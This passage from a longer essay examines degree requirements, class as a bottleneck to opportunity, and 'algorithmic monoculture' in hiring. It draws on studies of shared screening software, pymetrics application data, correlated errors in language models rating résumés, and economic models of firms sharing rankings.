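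The effect is small partly because managers still compare applicants with one another. A manager who no longer has to require a degree may still use it to choose between two candidates, and the applicants will usually include a graduate. *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 employers by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation. In the survey, 23 per cent had dropped some degree requirements in the past three years, but 76 per cent preferred candidates with a bachelor's degree even for jobs that didn't require one.

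Another reason is that the old requirement was often less strict than it looked. Before the change, only a little over half of new hires in the roles that Sigelman and colleagues followed had a bachelor's degree. Firms that changed only their advertisements had already tended to hire more people without degrees, so they may already have found many of the good candidates. *The Skillability Index* (Woodyard, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) also describes "Quiet Reformers", firms that hire many people without degrees but keep their advertisements traditional. Counting advertisements can therefore overstate how strict the bottleneck is, although a requirement that managers routinely ignore may still discourage people from applying.

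### What the newer studies add

People without degrees gain a lot when they do get these jobs. Sigelman and colleagues estimated that their pay rose by about 25 per cent, or $12,400 a year. In *Are decredentialed jobs a route to upward mobility?*, Lyttelton, Nelson and Wilmers (2025) used government administrative data and found a smaller gain of $6,000 a year. Their figure is a more convincing measure of what the job itself adds, because they compared these workers with similar people whose earnings had followed a similar path. The gain lasted at least five years and persisted when workers later changed jobs.

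Lyttelton and colleagues also confirm the main finding of the Burning Glass report, that most employers who drop the requirement keep hiring graduates. They found suggestive evidence that firms had trouble integrating workers without degrees and that existing staff resented the change. Employers have a reason to keep trying, since these workers cost less than graduates in the same job. According to Sigelman and colleagues, they are also more likely to stay for two years: 58 per cent do, compared with 48 per cent of graduates. But they may stay partly because other employers still won't consider them, in which case the firm is profiting from the bottleneck.

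Rao, Weathers and Martin (2026) examined more than 1,000 large employers in *Credential Fluency*, a study from the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, an organisation that promotes hiring by skill. They found that dropping degree requirements raised the share of hires with certificates or other credentials short of a degree by only 2 percentage points. This does not replace the earlier figure of 3.5 points, because a person can have both a degree and a certificate, or neither.

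Certificates could make the opportunity structure more plural by giving people cheaper and faster ways to show what they can do. Rao and colleagues found that women who earned a certificate gained about $1,600 a year and men $916. But Harris (2025), in *Credentialism at Work*, argues that certificates have started a "credentials arms race" of their own, which enriches the providers and leaves workers to bear the cost. Sánchez cites a count of almost two million credentials in the United States, and few employers can know what most of them are worth. Certificates help only if employers accept them in place of a degree instead of asking for both.

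American Compass' *BA Requirement Ban* proposes a law forbidding private employers to require a bachelor's degree or to use software that screens out applicants without one. This would remove the formal barrier, but it could do little to stop managers from preferring graduates, and employers might turn to another signal, as they did after the bans on credit checks.

Demand for graduates may be growing again. Palmer (2026), in *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important*, reports that 48 per cent of employers in a recent survey expect artificial intelligence to make degrees more important.

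### German training without early selection

Germany's technical training is the kind of alternative to a degree that Fishkin admires, but he objects to the country's early selection for the Gymnasium, which happens at about age ten in most states. The two views are consistent only if a country can have good vocational training without sorting children that early.

Research on early tracking gives him some support. In 2006, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared primary and secondary school test scores across countries. Inequality in scores grew more between the two stages in countries that separated children early, while average results did not improve and may have fallen. In the 1970s Finland moved the choice between academic and vocational schooling from age 11 to 16. Tuomas Pekkarinen, Roope Uusitalo and Sari Kerr found in 2009 that this weakened the link between fathers' and sons'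 incomes by about 23 per cent. Finland kept its vocational schools, so vocational training does not depend on selecting children at ten or eleven.

Track placement in Germany may be less final than it looks. In a 2017 study, Christian Dustmann, Patrick Puhani and Uta Schönberg examined pupils whose month of birth affected their track, because the older children in a class are more likely to enter a higher one. They found no long-term effect of track on these pupils' wages or employment, which they attributed to later chances to change track. The finding applies to pupils on the borderline between tracks, and is little evidence about a child whose teachers never considered the Gymnasium. It supports Fishkin's view that an early decision does less harm when people can reverse it.

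Vocational training can also narrow people's options later in life. Hanushek, Woessmann and two colleagues found in 2017 that it helped young people find work, but that people with a general education were more likely to have jobs at older ages, perhaps because they could adapt more easily to economic change. An apprentice who trains as a printer at seventeen may need a new occupation at forty-five. A country that copied German training would therefore need colleges that admit adults even more.

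### Class and money

Fishkin argues that class is the most pervasive bottleneck. It affects where children live, which schools they attend, whom they know and whether they can afford college, and so nearly every path they might take. Even financially comfortable parents fear that their children will fall behind, so they push them towards well-paid careers.

Fishkin's idea of unbundling goods is meant to ease this pressure. Suppose a woman could be a corporate lawyer or a nursery teacher and would much prefer to teach. If good schools, health care and college are expensive, taking the lower salary means giving her children fewer opportunities. If these goods are cheap or free, she can teach without that sacrifice. Making them cheap or free also helps children whose parents never had the choice.

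The economist Miles Corak, in *Joseph Fishkin’s book, “Bottlenecks,” explains why inequality lowers social mobility*, thinks this makes it impossible to discuss social mobility without discussing inequality. He argues that politicians prefer to talk about helping poor children rise because that keeps attention on the behaviour of poor families and away from the rich. He quotes Fishkin as saying that anyone who cares about equal opportunity should also care about "limiting inequality of income and wealth".

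Corak accepts that money is far from the only influence on children. Higher-income parents differ from other parents in many ways, some of which would matter even if incomes were equal. He argues that inequality also changes what families compete for. When the gap between a good job and an ordinary one grows, richer parents have more reason to hire tutors and buy houses near the best schools, and more money to do it with. Giving a poor family a few thousand dollars would not stop this competition, so a study that found only a small benefit from such a payment would not refute him.

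Durlauf made a related point on the podcast about the "Great Gatsby curve", the finding that children's economic positions tend to depend more on their parents' where inequality is greater. He called the evidence strong. The pattern alone does not show that inequality is the cause, since countries with high inequality may also have worse schools or more segregated cities. In his work, Durlauf treats segregation as part of the mechanism, because richer families move away from poorer ones as the gap between them grows.

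### A law against class discrimination

If class is such a severe bottleneck, the law could treat it like race. Someone from a poor family could then challenge any hiring practice that excluded poor people more often than others, and the employer would have to show that the job required it. A degree requirement would be easy to challenge, since young people from the poorest quarter of families meet it about a quarter as often as those from the richest.

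Fishkin doubts that such a law is the answer, because employers would have to justify nearly everything they do. Relevant experience, clear writing, good references and confidence in an interview all favour people from richer families. If money shapes abilities from early childhood, even a well-designed test of ability will show a class gap.

The law would have practical problems too. Employers do not usually know what an applicant's parents earned, and they would have to ask to find out whether they were complying. A court would have to decide how to classify the daughter of a plumber who earned more than a teacher. The law would also intervene late, since most of the difference between the 14 per cent and the 58 per cent arises before these young people apply for a graduate job.

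A narrower law would avoid most of these difficulties. A legislature could require employers to justify degree requirements specifically, no matter who complained, much as several states singled out credit checks. Poor white applicants, who usually have no such claim under Title VII, would have the same claim as black applicants, and no applicant would have to prove their class. Judging by the Burning Glass results, such a law would change many more advertisements than hires unless employers also found another way to assess applicants.

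## Shared hiring software and people rejected everywhere

An employer that stops asking for degrees still has to sort its applicants, and many employers leave the first sort to software. Many buy it from the same few vendors, so a person who scores badly at one employer may score badly at the next. Researchers call this reliance on shared software an "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmland that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. They fear it leads to systemic rejection, in which every employer in a field turns the same person down.

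### How employers come to share software

A typical résumé screener picks out an applicant's past jobs, schools and skills, compares them with what the employer wants, and produces a score. Employers already use such scores to draw up shortlists for human managers, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Some systems learn what an employer wants from its existing staff. Amazon's first screening algorithm, for example, marked down applicants from women's colleges, partly because most of the employees in its training data were men. In newer systems, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the résumé and the job description and rates the match.

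Other products test applicants directly. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play up to sixteen online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it collected the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job and trained a model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

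*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites 2025 survey evidence that 62 per cent of companies in the United Kingdom use AI for hiring. The American figures are older. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, which found that over 90 per cent of employers used software to screen or rank applicants. It also reports that by May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, America's largest companies by revenue, used one vendor, HireVue. In 2021 HireVue had put its share at just over 30 per cent. Some of that growth may have come from its purchase of another vendor, Modern Hire. These figures do not show how many employers let software reject applicants without human review.

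Most employers cannot build such systems themselves, and they can end up sharing one without knowing it. At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one company. A vendor may also build a separate model for each client from the same data, and competing vendors may build their products on the same language model.

### Ten employers and a thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer's software rejects 60 per cent of them. If the ten decisions are unrelated, the chance that all ten employers reject a given person is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. If all ten use the same system, the chance is 60 per cent. The table also shows what happens if groups of employers share a system, assuming different systems make unrelated decisions.

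| Systems in use | Rejected by all ten | Accepted by all ten | Average acceptances per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 6 people | Almost nobody | 4 |
| Five, each shared by two employers | 78 | 10 | 4 |
| Two, each shared by five employers | 360 | 160 | 4 |
| One | 600 | 400 | 4 |

The average never changes, because each employer always accepts 400 people. Neither an employer checking its own records nor an auditor examining the employers one at a time could tell which row of the table applied.

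### When an arbitrary rule becomes a wrong

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman asked what is wrong with software that rejects people for no good reason. They start with a human manager who will interview only candidates with purple shoelaces. They doubt that this silly rule wrongs anyone. The most plausible complaint is that it serves the manager's own aims badly, and it is hard to see why she would owe it to strangers to be efficient. She would wrong applicants if she had promised to use other criteria or if she rejected them for their race, but then the wrong would be the broken promise or the discrimination.

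Software can pick up rules as odd as the one about shoelaces. A model "overfits" when it learns an accident of its training data. One image classifier told wolves from dogs largely by detecting snow, because people tend to photograph wolves in winter landscapes. In Creel and Hellman's hiring example, the few Williams College graduates in the training data all happen to be terrible employees, so the model rejects everyone who went there. A Williams graduate can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses this model, but she is shut out of much of the labour market if most employers do.

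Creel and Hellman argue that a harm this large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. An accurate rule has some justification because it helps employers find good staff, but Creel and Hellman think this may not be enough when the exclusion is wide and the opportunity is as important as a job or a loan. In Fishkin's example, how much prejudice against red hair matters likewise depends on how many employers share it.

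Creel and Hellman add that the usual tests of fairness can miss this harm because they compare groups. A model can treat men and women, or black and white applicants, equally well while misjudging the same few individuals at every firm. They would like governments to stop any one company's algorithms from dominating hiring, but they doubt that this would be enough, since rival companies often train their models on the same data. Models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs, have made the same odd mistakes, such as taking a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. Creel and Hellman therefore also propose adding some randomness to the decisions.

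### Whether more people end up without jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the software. If the ten employers have 200 vacancies and fill them all, 800 of the 1,000 applicants will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a system. If they all use one ranking, the first employer hires the top applicant, the next hires the runner-up, and so on down the list, so the runner-up still gets a job. They add that passing a screen is worth little to someone who never gets hired.

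Sharing a system greatly increases the number of people who fail every screen but, like the end of the diploma rule at Duke Power, it mainly changes who goes without a job rather than how many people do. The table can be misread on this point. Shared software can also lower the average quality of the people hired, even when it is more accurate than the systems it replaces, as Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

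The stronger worry is that the same people are rejected every time. Suppose jobs last a year, after which everyone applies again. If chance decided each year who got the 200 jobs, each person would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5) of going five years without work. If the same ranking decided every year, 80 per cent of people would go all five years without work.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that no decent algorithm would keep its ranking fixed, because people gain qualifications and experience. They also point out that the same person can be rejected everywhere year after year even when employers rank candidates differently. For example, if one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, each firm hires its favourite and B has no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still has no job.

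The example is correct, but the point about experience partly weakens their argument. A person whom every employer rejects gains no new work experience, so an algorithm that updates its ranking will probably move her further down. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the longer people are out of work, the fewer interviews they get.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that shared software is especially likely to shut out a whole racial or social group. If each available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, using several would help, because they might disfavour different groups. If none did, a single shared algorithm could not leave an entire group without work, but a mixture of several could by bad luck. Their argument does not settle which case is closer to how actual software behaves.

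Fishkin favors variety among employers mainly because it lets a person who fails one employer's standard look for another employer with a different one. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues compared people who sent thirty applications with people who sent one. Those who sent thirty were about seven times as likely to find a job when employers' preferences were unrelated, but only about twice as likely when all the employers used the same language model. Variety therefore helps most those who have the time and money to keep applying.

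### Five things that could be plural

Creel returned to the subject in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, which she wrote with Shomik Jain, Vinith Suriyakumar and Ashia Wilson. They describe shared software as a severe bottleneck in Fishkin's sense. It is strict because the same features of a résumé count heavily wherever a person applies, and it is pervasive because so many jobs lie behind it. They call for algorithmic pluralism, a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits access to opportunity. They think Fishkin's book does not fully settle what would have to be plural, and they consider five possibilities:

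1. **Components.** Employers' systems use different kinds of model, or their designers train them for different objectives.
2. **Criteria.** One system rewards skill with numbers and another rewards skill with the hands.
3. **Processes.** Employers differ in how they reach a decision, for example in when a person reviews the software's scores.
4. **Decision-makers.** Many separate organisations decide who gets opportunities.
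5. **Opportunity.** People with different skills, identities and histories have a variety of chances to get jobs and other things they value.

Separate institutions, such as an army, an orchestra and a hedge fund, tend to look for different abilities, so different people succeed at each.

To separate them, Jain and his co-authors imagine a very rich society in which one algorithm scores everybody. The top 99 per cent receive a good standard of living and a free choice of meaningful work. The algorithm changes every year, so a different 1 per cent miss out. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion and lacks the first four kinds of pluralism, but nearly everyone has good opportunities and those who miss out soon get another chance. They conclude that only the fifth kind is necessary, and that the others are valuable only so far as they help bring it about.

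They are right that counting gatekeepers is not enough, and Fishkin recognises this too. Having ten employers with ten different models does not help an applicant if all ten models favour the same small group. The fifth kind is also easier to check than the second, because a researcher can see who gets accepted without working out why a complicated model scored them as it did.

But the imagined society is a counterexample to only one of the arguments for many gatekeepers, the one about mistakes, since a mistake there sets a person back only a year. Someone with an unfamiliar business idea still has nobody else to ask. And if next year's officials accept 60 per cent instead of 99, or stop changing who misses out, the people they reject will have no independent employer to turn to.

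Jain and his co-authors could reply that people whose access is so insecure do not really have plural opportunity. This is reasonable, but it would make independent gatekeepers nearly necessary in practice. They already accept that achieving the fifth kind might require one or more of the others. They also leave out Fishkin's principle that a society should have many values and goals, arguing that algorithms rarely determine which roles a society has or rewards. Their conclusion is therefore best read as a test for hiring software, and it gives no reason for a whole society to do without independent gatekeepers.

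### Whether severity comes before legitimacy

*Algorithmic Pluralism* also concludes that the severity of a bottleneck should take priority over its legitimacy. The paper divides legitimacy into a mathematical part, accuracy, and a social part, whether the employer has a good reason for predicting what the software predicts and for allocating jobs on that basis. It accepts that a lack of legitimacy can be enough to justify intervening, but argues that severity can be enough too, even when the software is accurate and its purpose is sound.

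They quote Fishkin's remark that the importance of loosening a bottleneck "turns in significant part on how severe the bottleneck is". This remark supports their view of which systems to examine first. A regulator with a small staff should worry more about a fairly accurate system that 500 companies use than about an inaccurate one that a single bakery uses.

But as with the English requirement, the choice between dropping the system and helping people pass it depends on how legitimate the system is, not on how severe a bottleneck it is. Fishkin's insistence on many gatekeepers fits better with giving priority to severity than with the claim that only access is necessary, because he objects to a single authority even when it chooses well.

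### The first measurements

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the first mathematical measure of systemic rejection. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share that unrelated decisions would produce:

*H* = (share rejected by all) / (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ),

where *r*₁ is the first decision-maker's rejection rate, *r*₂ the second's, and so on. A value of 1 means that the decisions overlap no more than chance would predict. In the example of the ten employers, *H* is 1 if they all use different systems and about 99 if they all use the same one.

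The ratio measures how far decisions coincide, so reading it as a measure of harm can be misleading. If two employers share a system that rejects 10 per cent of applicants, *H* is 10. If the system rejects 60 per cent, *H* is only about 1.7, although six times as many people are rejected by both employers.

To find out what raises the ratio, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on German credit records and American census data. The models predicted outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance, and the researchers counted a wrong prediction as a rejection. Models that learned from the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models that learned from separate samples, even though their overall error rates were almost identical. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a study that compared only groups would have missed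 much of it.

The results were less clear when the models were built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs of celebrities, these models failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch did. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models from learning the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs.

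None of these models screened job applicants. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues, including four of the same researchers, studied machine-learning systems already in use and again reported homogeneous outcomes.

### Four million real applications

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, which gave Bommasani and colleagues records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, its software did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. Employers usually rejected those applicants because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many to read.

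Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended 10 per cent for none of them. If it had rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants for each position independently, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions. The researchers allowed for those differences and still found more systemic rejection than expected by chance, whatever the number of applications. Part of the reason is that pymetrics let people take its tests only once every 330 days, so a poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year.

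Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4 per cent, or about 21 people, were not recommended for any of them. About 84 per cent of applicants applied for only one pymetrics position, so their records cannot show any overlap in rejections across positions.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, as if they had applied for everything. Every applicant passed at least 52. When the researchers limited people to positions that similar applicants had tried, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated. The software therefore made the search longer for some people, but no one in the sample was rejected everywhere.

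A vendor's overall figures can also hide a racial bottleneck. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a gap too small to prompt an investigation under American guidelines. But those guidelines apply to individual jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a disparate impact on black applicants in about 11 per cent of positions, which received a quarter of all applications from black people.

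The study has no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Some of those who failed every time may have been unsuited to the jobs, in which case the overlap would reflect accurate judgment. The researchers also do not know whom the employers hired.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers may not avoid a monoculture by choosing different language models, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the overlap may grow as models improve.

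They then had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. That is far fewer than the 75 per cent who would have got none if every employer had used the same model, but far more than the 0.3 per cent expected if the employers' decisions had been unrelated. All the employers in each simulated market advertised the same job, so the results exaggerate the overlap in rejections that an applicant would face if she applied for several kinds of work.

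Bone and colleagues investigated when in a model's development this agreement arises. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, a stage called post-training. The researchers tested ten models before and after post-training. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for a job, and the researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. If the models had chosen at random, the share would have been about 1 per cent.

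Most of the increase seems to have come from better judgment. After post-training, the models gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy, so they agreed more often about who was stronger. On Fishkin's chart, the screening became both more legitimate and more severe. A firm that tested only its own model would see its choices improve but miss their growing overlap with other firms' choices.

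Some of the agreement was harder to defend, because post-training made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older applicants. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for applicants over 45 and 14.5 per cent for those under 35. Differences in qualifications cannot explain this gap, because the researchers varied only age, race and sex in each profile.

Both studies are simulations that used models no longer among the strongest. Bone and colleagues tested only models small enough to run on a single chip. Employers may give their software different instructions, or combine its scores with other information, which would make their decisions less alike.

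### Whether human recruiters were ever independent

Hiring software makes a monoculture worse only if the people it replaced disagreed with one another more than employers using the software do. Bommasani and colleagues looked for evidence in an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. If the companies had decided independently, 6.4 per cent of the invented applicants would have had no reply after ten applications, but the actual figure was 3.2 per cent. After twenty applications, the expected figure was 0.4 per cent and the actual figure was 0.5 per cent. Overall, the replies were consistent with independent decisions.

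This comparison is biased in favor of human recruiters because Kline and his colleagues designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences on which recruiters would agree. Real applicants differ in experience, education and gaps in employment, and many recruiters react to those differences in the same way. Some of the companies probably also used screening software. The experiment suggests that employers' reactions to similar applicants vary independently, but it doesn't show how often they would all reject the same real person.

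In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues accept that hiring managers often agreed about applicants before software arrived, because their companies needed similar people and because they shared social prejudices. Employers could also copy one another's requirements without software, as the spread of diploma rules and credit checks shows. But human prejudice varied between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kline and his colleagues' finding that about a fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. A black applicant whom those firms ignored had a better chance elsewhere, but could lose it if the other firms adopted software with the same bias.

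A fair test would follow the same real applicants through several companies' recruiters and several vendors' software, and record who eventually found work. Nobody has yet done this. Even the pymetrics records cover only one vendor's games. The researchers' access to those records ended on 31 December 2025, and their agreement required them to delete the data within a day.

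## Varied models and lotteries among qualified applicants

Employers would be less likely to reject the same applicants if they used different screening models or drew lots among applicants with similar scores. Either change might cause them to miss some good hires. Researchers have studied this loss mainly with mathematical models and simulations, and find that employers and applicants do not always gain from the same arrangement.

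### Two firms and three candidates

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan describe two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but neither firm knows how much. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

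Suppose Ana is worth 10 to a firm, Ben 4 and Cleo 2. The correct ranking is Ana, Ben, Cleo, and a mistaken one is Ben, Cleo, Ana. Each recruiter produces the correct ranking 60 per cent of the time and the algorithm 80 per cent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire Ben and Cleo and miss Ana whenever it is wrong, which is 20 per cent of the time. If both use recruiters and only one recruiter is wrong, the firms still hire Ana and Ben. Even if the firm with the mistaken ranking goes first and takes Ben, the other firm takes Ana. They miss her only when both recruiters are wrong, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

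The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 6.36 | 6.08 |
| The algorithm | 7.28 | 6.20 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 6.20, less than the 6.36 each would get if both kept their recruiters. Cleo benefits from their choice of the algorithm, because she gets a job whenever the firms miss Ana.

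Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will lead firms into this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings put different people first, the person at the top of a ranking must be better on average than the person ranked second. The firm that hires last then gains from using a new, independent ranking. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better people behind.

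Several standard models of noisy ranking meet both conditions, but others do not. In one of the others, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with fifteen candidates, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms lose about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms, the average quality of hires falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

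It matters whether the recruiters make their mistakes independently. If a shared prejudice led them to misjudge Ana together more than 20 per cent of the time, the firms would do better with the algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so human mistakes do overlap.

### What changes in a large market

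Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to many firms and a large population of applicants. All the firms want the same qualities, but each has only an estimate of an applicant's true value, which includes a random error. The error for a given applicant is the same at every firm if the firms share an algorithm, and independent across firms if they don't. Applicants differ in which firms they prefer, and each accepts the best offer she gets. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and the firms fill every job.

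With enough firms in the market, separate judgments select better applicants than a shared algorithm does, even if the algorithm is far more accurate than any one firm. When firms judge separately, an applicant needs only one of them to rate her highly enough, so her highest rating decides whether she gets a job. Suppose Alice is better than Bob, but any single firm has a 25 per cent chance of rating Bob higher. As the number of firms grows, the chance that Bob's highest rating beats Alice's falls towards zero. The firms end up hiring almost only the best applicants, although each firm judges badly and they share no information. A shared algorithm, by contrast, makes as many mistakes with a hundred firms as with two.

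With a shared algorithm, an offer from one firm means an offer from all, so every applicant who gets a job gets her first choice. With separate judgments, the best applicants are almost certain of a job, but often at a firm lower on their list. A strong applicant who fears unemployment should therefore prefer separate judgments, while a weaker one should prefer the shared algorithm, because she gets a job only if it overrates her.

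Separate judgments also favour people who have the means to keep applying, as in the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated. With a shared algorithm, extra applications don't improve the chance of getting a job. Peng and Garg note that American college applicants who sent fifteen or more applications through the Common App, a shared application system, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

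These results depend on the kind of mistakes that firms make. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, showed that if very large errors are common enough, firms in a large market that judge applicants separately end up hiring at random. An applicant can get a job if just one firm greatly overestimates them, and with many firms, nearly everyone has a similar chance of that happening.

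The assumption that all firms want the same qualities matters more for Fishkin, who hopes employers will value different things. Peng and Garg expect that a shared algorithm would do more harm if firms wanted different qualities, because it would give less weight to the strengths that suit an applicant to one particular firm. Their model may therefore understate how much applicants with unusual talents gain from firms using different algorithms.

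Firms may also agree more about some groups than about others. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, found that when colleges' rankings of one group become more alike, more students in every group get their first choice, but more members of that group get no place. Suppose two colleges each accept 30 per cent of the applicants from each of two groups. If their decisions about one group are unrelated, 51 per cent of that group get at least one offer. If the colleges always agree about the other group, only 30 per cent of that group get one. An auditor who checked each college separately would find the same acceptance rate for both groups.

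### How much the firms lose

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when each firm selfishly chooses its own ranking method, the firms' combined result is at least half the best they could achieve. This holds for any number of firms and ranking methods.

The proof compares the hires firms would make under the best arrangement with those they actually make. If rivals have already taken people who account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the actual hires must be worth at least that half. Otherwise, people worth more than half that value are still available when each firm's turn comes. The firms could expect at least that much by switching methods one at a time, and since none gains by switching, they must already be doing as well.

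The limit holds only if, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely than not to put the better one ahead. The limit weakens as prejudice violates this condition, and enough prejudice removes it entirely. A possible loss of half is also not very reassuring, though Hedden and Raghavan point out that losses should usually be much smaller.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, give a less extreme example. Half the applicants in a market are highly productive, and two firms together have enough jobs for half the applicants. If one firm's software reads CVs and the other's reads reference letters, 73 per cent of the people they hire are highly productive. If both read the same documents, the figure is 69 per cent. Hiring at random would give 50 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from screening applicants rather than from using different documents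 to do it.

The firms would need their software to choose different documents, and language models are bad at this kind of task. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for two copies of the same model.

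Firms that share a score can also compete for the same candidate. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, the best candidate has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and the next best has an 80 per cent chance. If both firms interview the best candidate, they will hire at most one person. If one firm interviews each candidate, they will make 1.7 hires on average. Sharing software can therefore leave jobs unfilled, which is an exception to Hedden and Raghavan's point that sharing does not change how many people find work.

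Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms do much better when they interview different candidates from one another, even if this means skipping some strong ones. But a firm might need hundreds of past cases to work out from its own records whom its rivals are interviewing, so the vendor that scores the applicants would have to tell its clients how many other firms are interviewing each one. More applicants would then get interviews, although firms would still use the vendor's score to decide who was worth considering.

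Hedden and Raghavan suggest, as another solution, that a vendor pool the information behind many separate judgments into one score. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms using the pooled score hired slightly better people than firms that judged separately, and both did better than firms sharing an ordinary algorithm. They also found that firms with separate algorithms discover more overlooked talent than firms sharing an ordinary one, since a candidate who scores badly at first on one algorithm may still get a trial through another. Firms using the pooled score discovered about as much overlooked talent as firms with separate algorithms.

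They doubt that pooling is practical, because someone would have to collect every recruiter's opinion of every candidate. A pluralist would also object that pooling would make everyone depend on one score.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. If two models are each right about 90 of 100 applicants but wrong about different people, their predictions differ for 20 applicants. This can happen because employers can rarely tell for certain from the available records how well someone will do a job, and several patterns fit past data about equally well. One model may give more weight to experience and another to education. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), unless a model is already as accurate as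 the data allow, there is always another of similar accuracy that makes different predictions.

An applicant rejected by one model may reasonably ask why the employer didn't use the model that would have accepted her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this problem a "crisis of justifiability". The employer can't answer that its model is more accurate, so it needs another reason for its choice.

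One good reason to choose a model is that it treats groups more equally. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often train many equally accurate models and pick the one with the least disparate impact. Suppose two models predict performance equally well, but one recommends 50 per cent of white applicants and 35 per cent of black applicants, while the other recommends 46 and 43 per cent. The employer has no business reason to prefer the first. But choosing the second does not help the individuals of either race whom it misjudges.

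The employer could also combine several models and accept the applicants most of them select. Its decisions would then depend less on which model it happened to train. But if every employer combined similar models, they would all reject the same people, so a method that makes each firm's decisions less arbitrary could create a stricter bottleneck across the market.

More accurate models may also be less varied. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical decisions, reports that models' predictions differ less when extra capacity makes the models more accurate. This is welcome when the shared predictions are correct, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models also have more of their mistakes in common.

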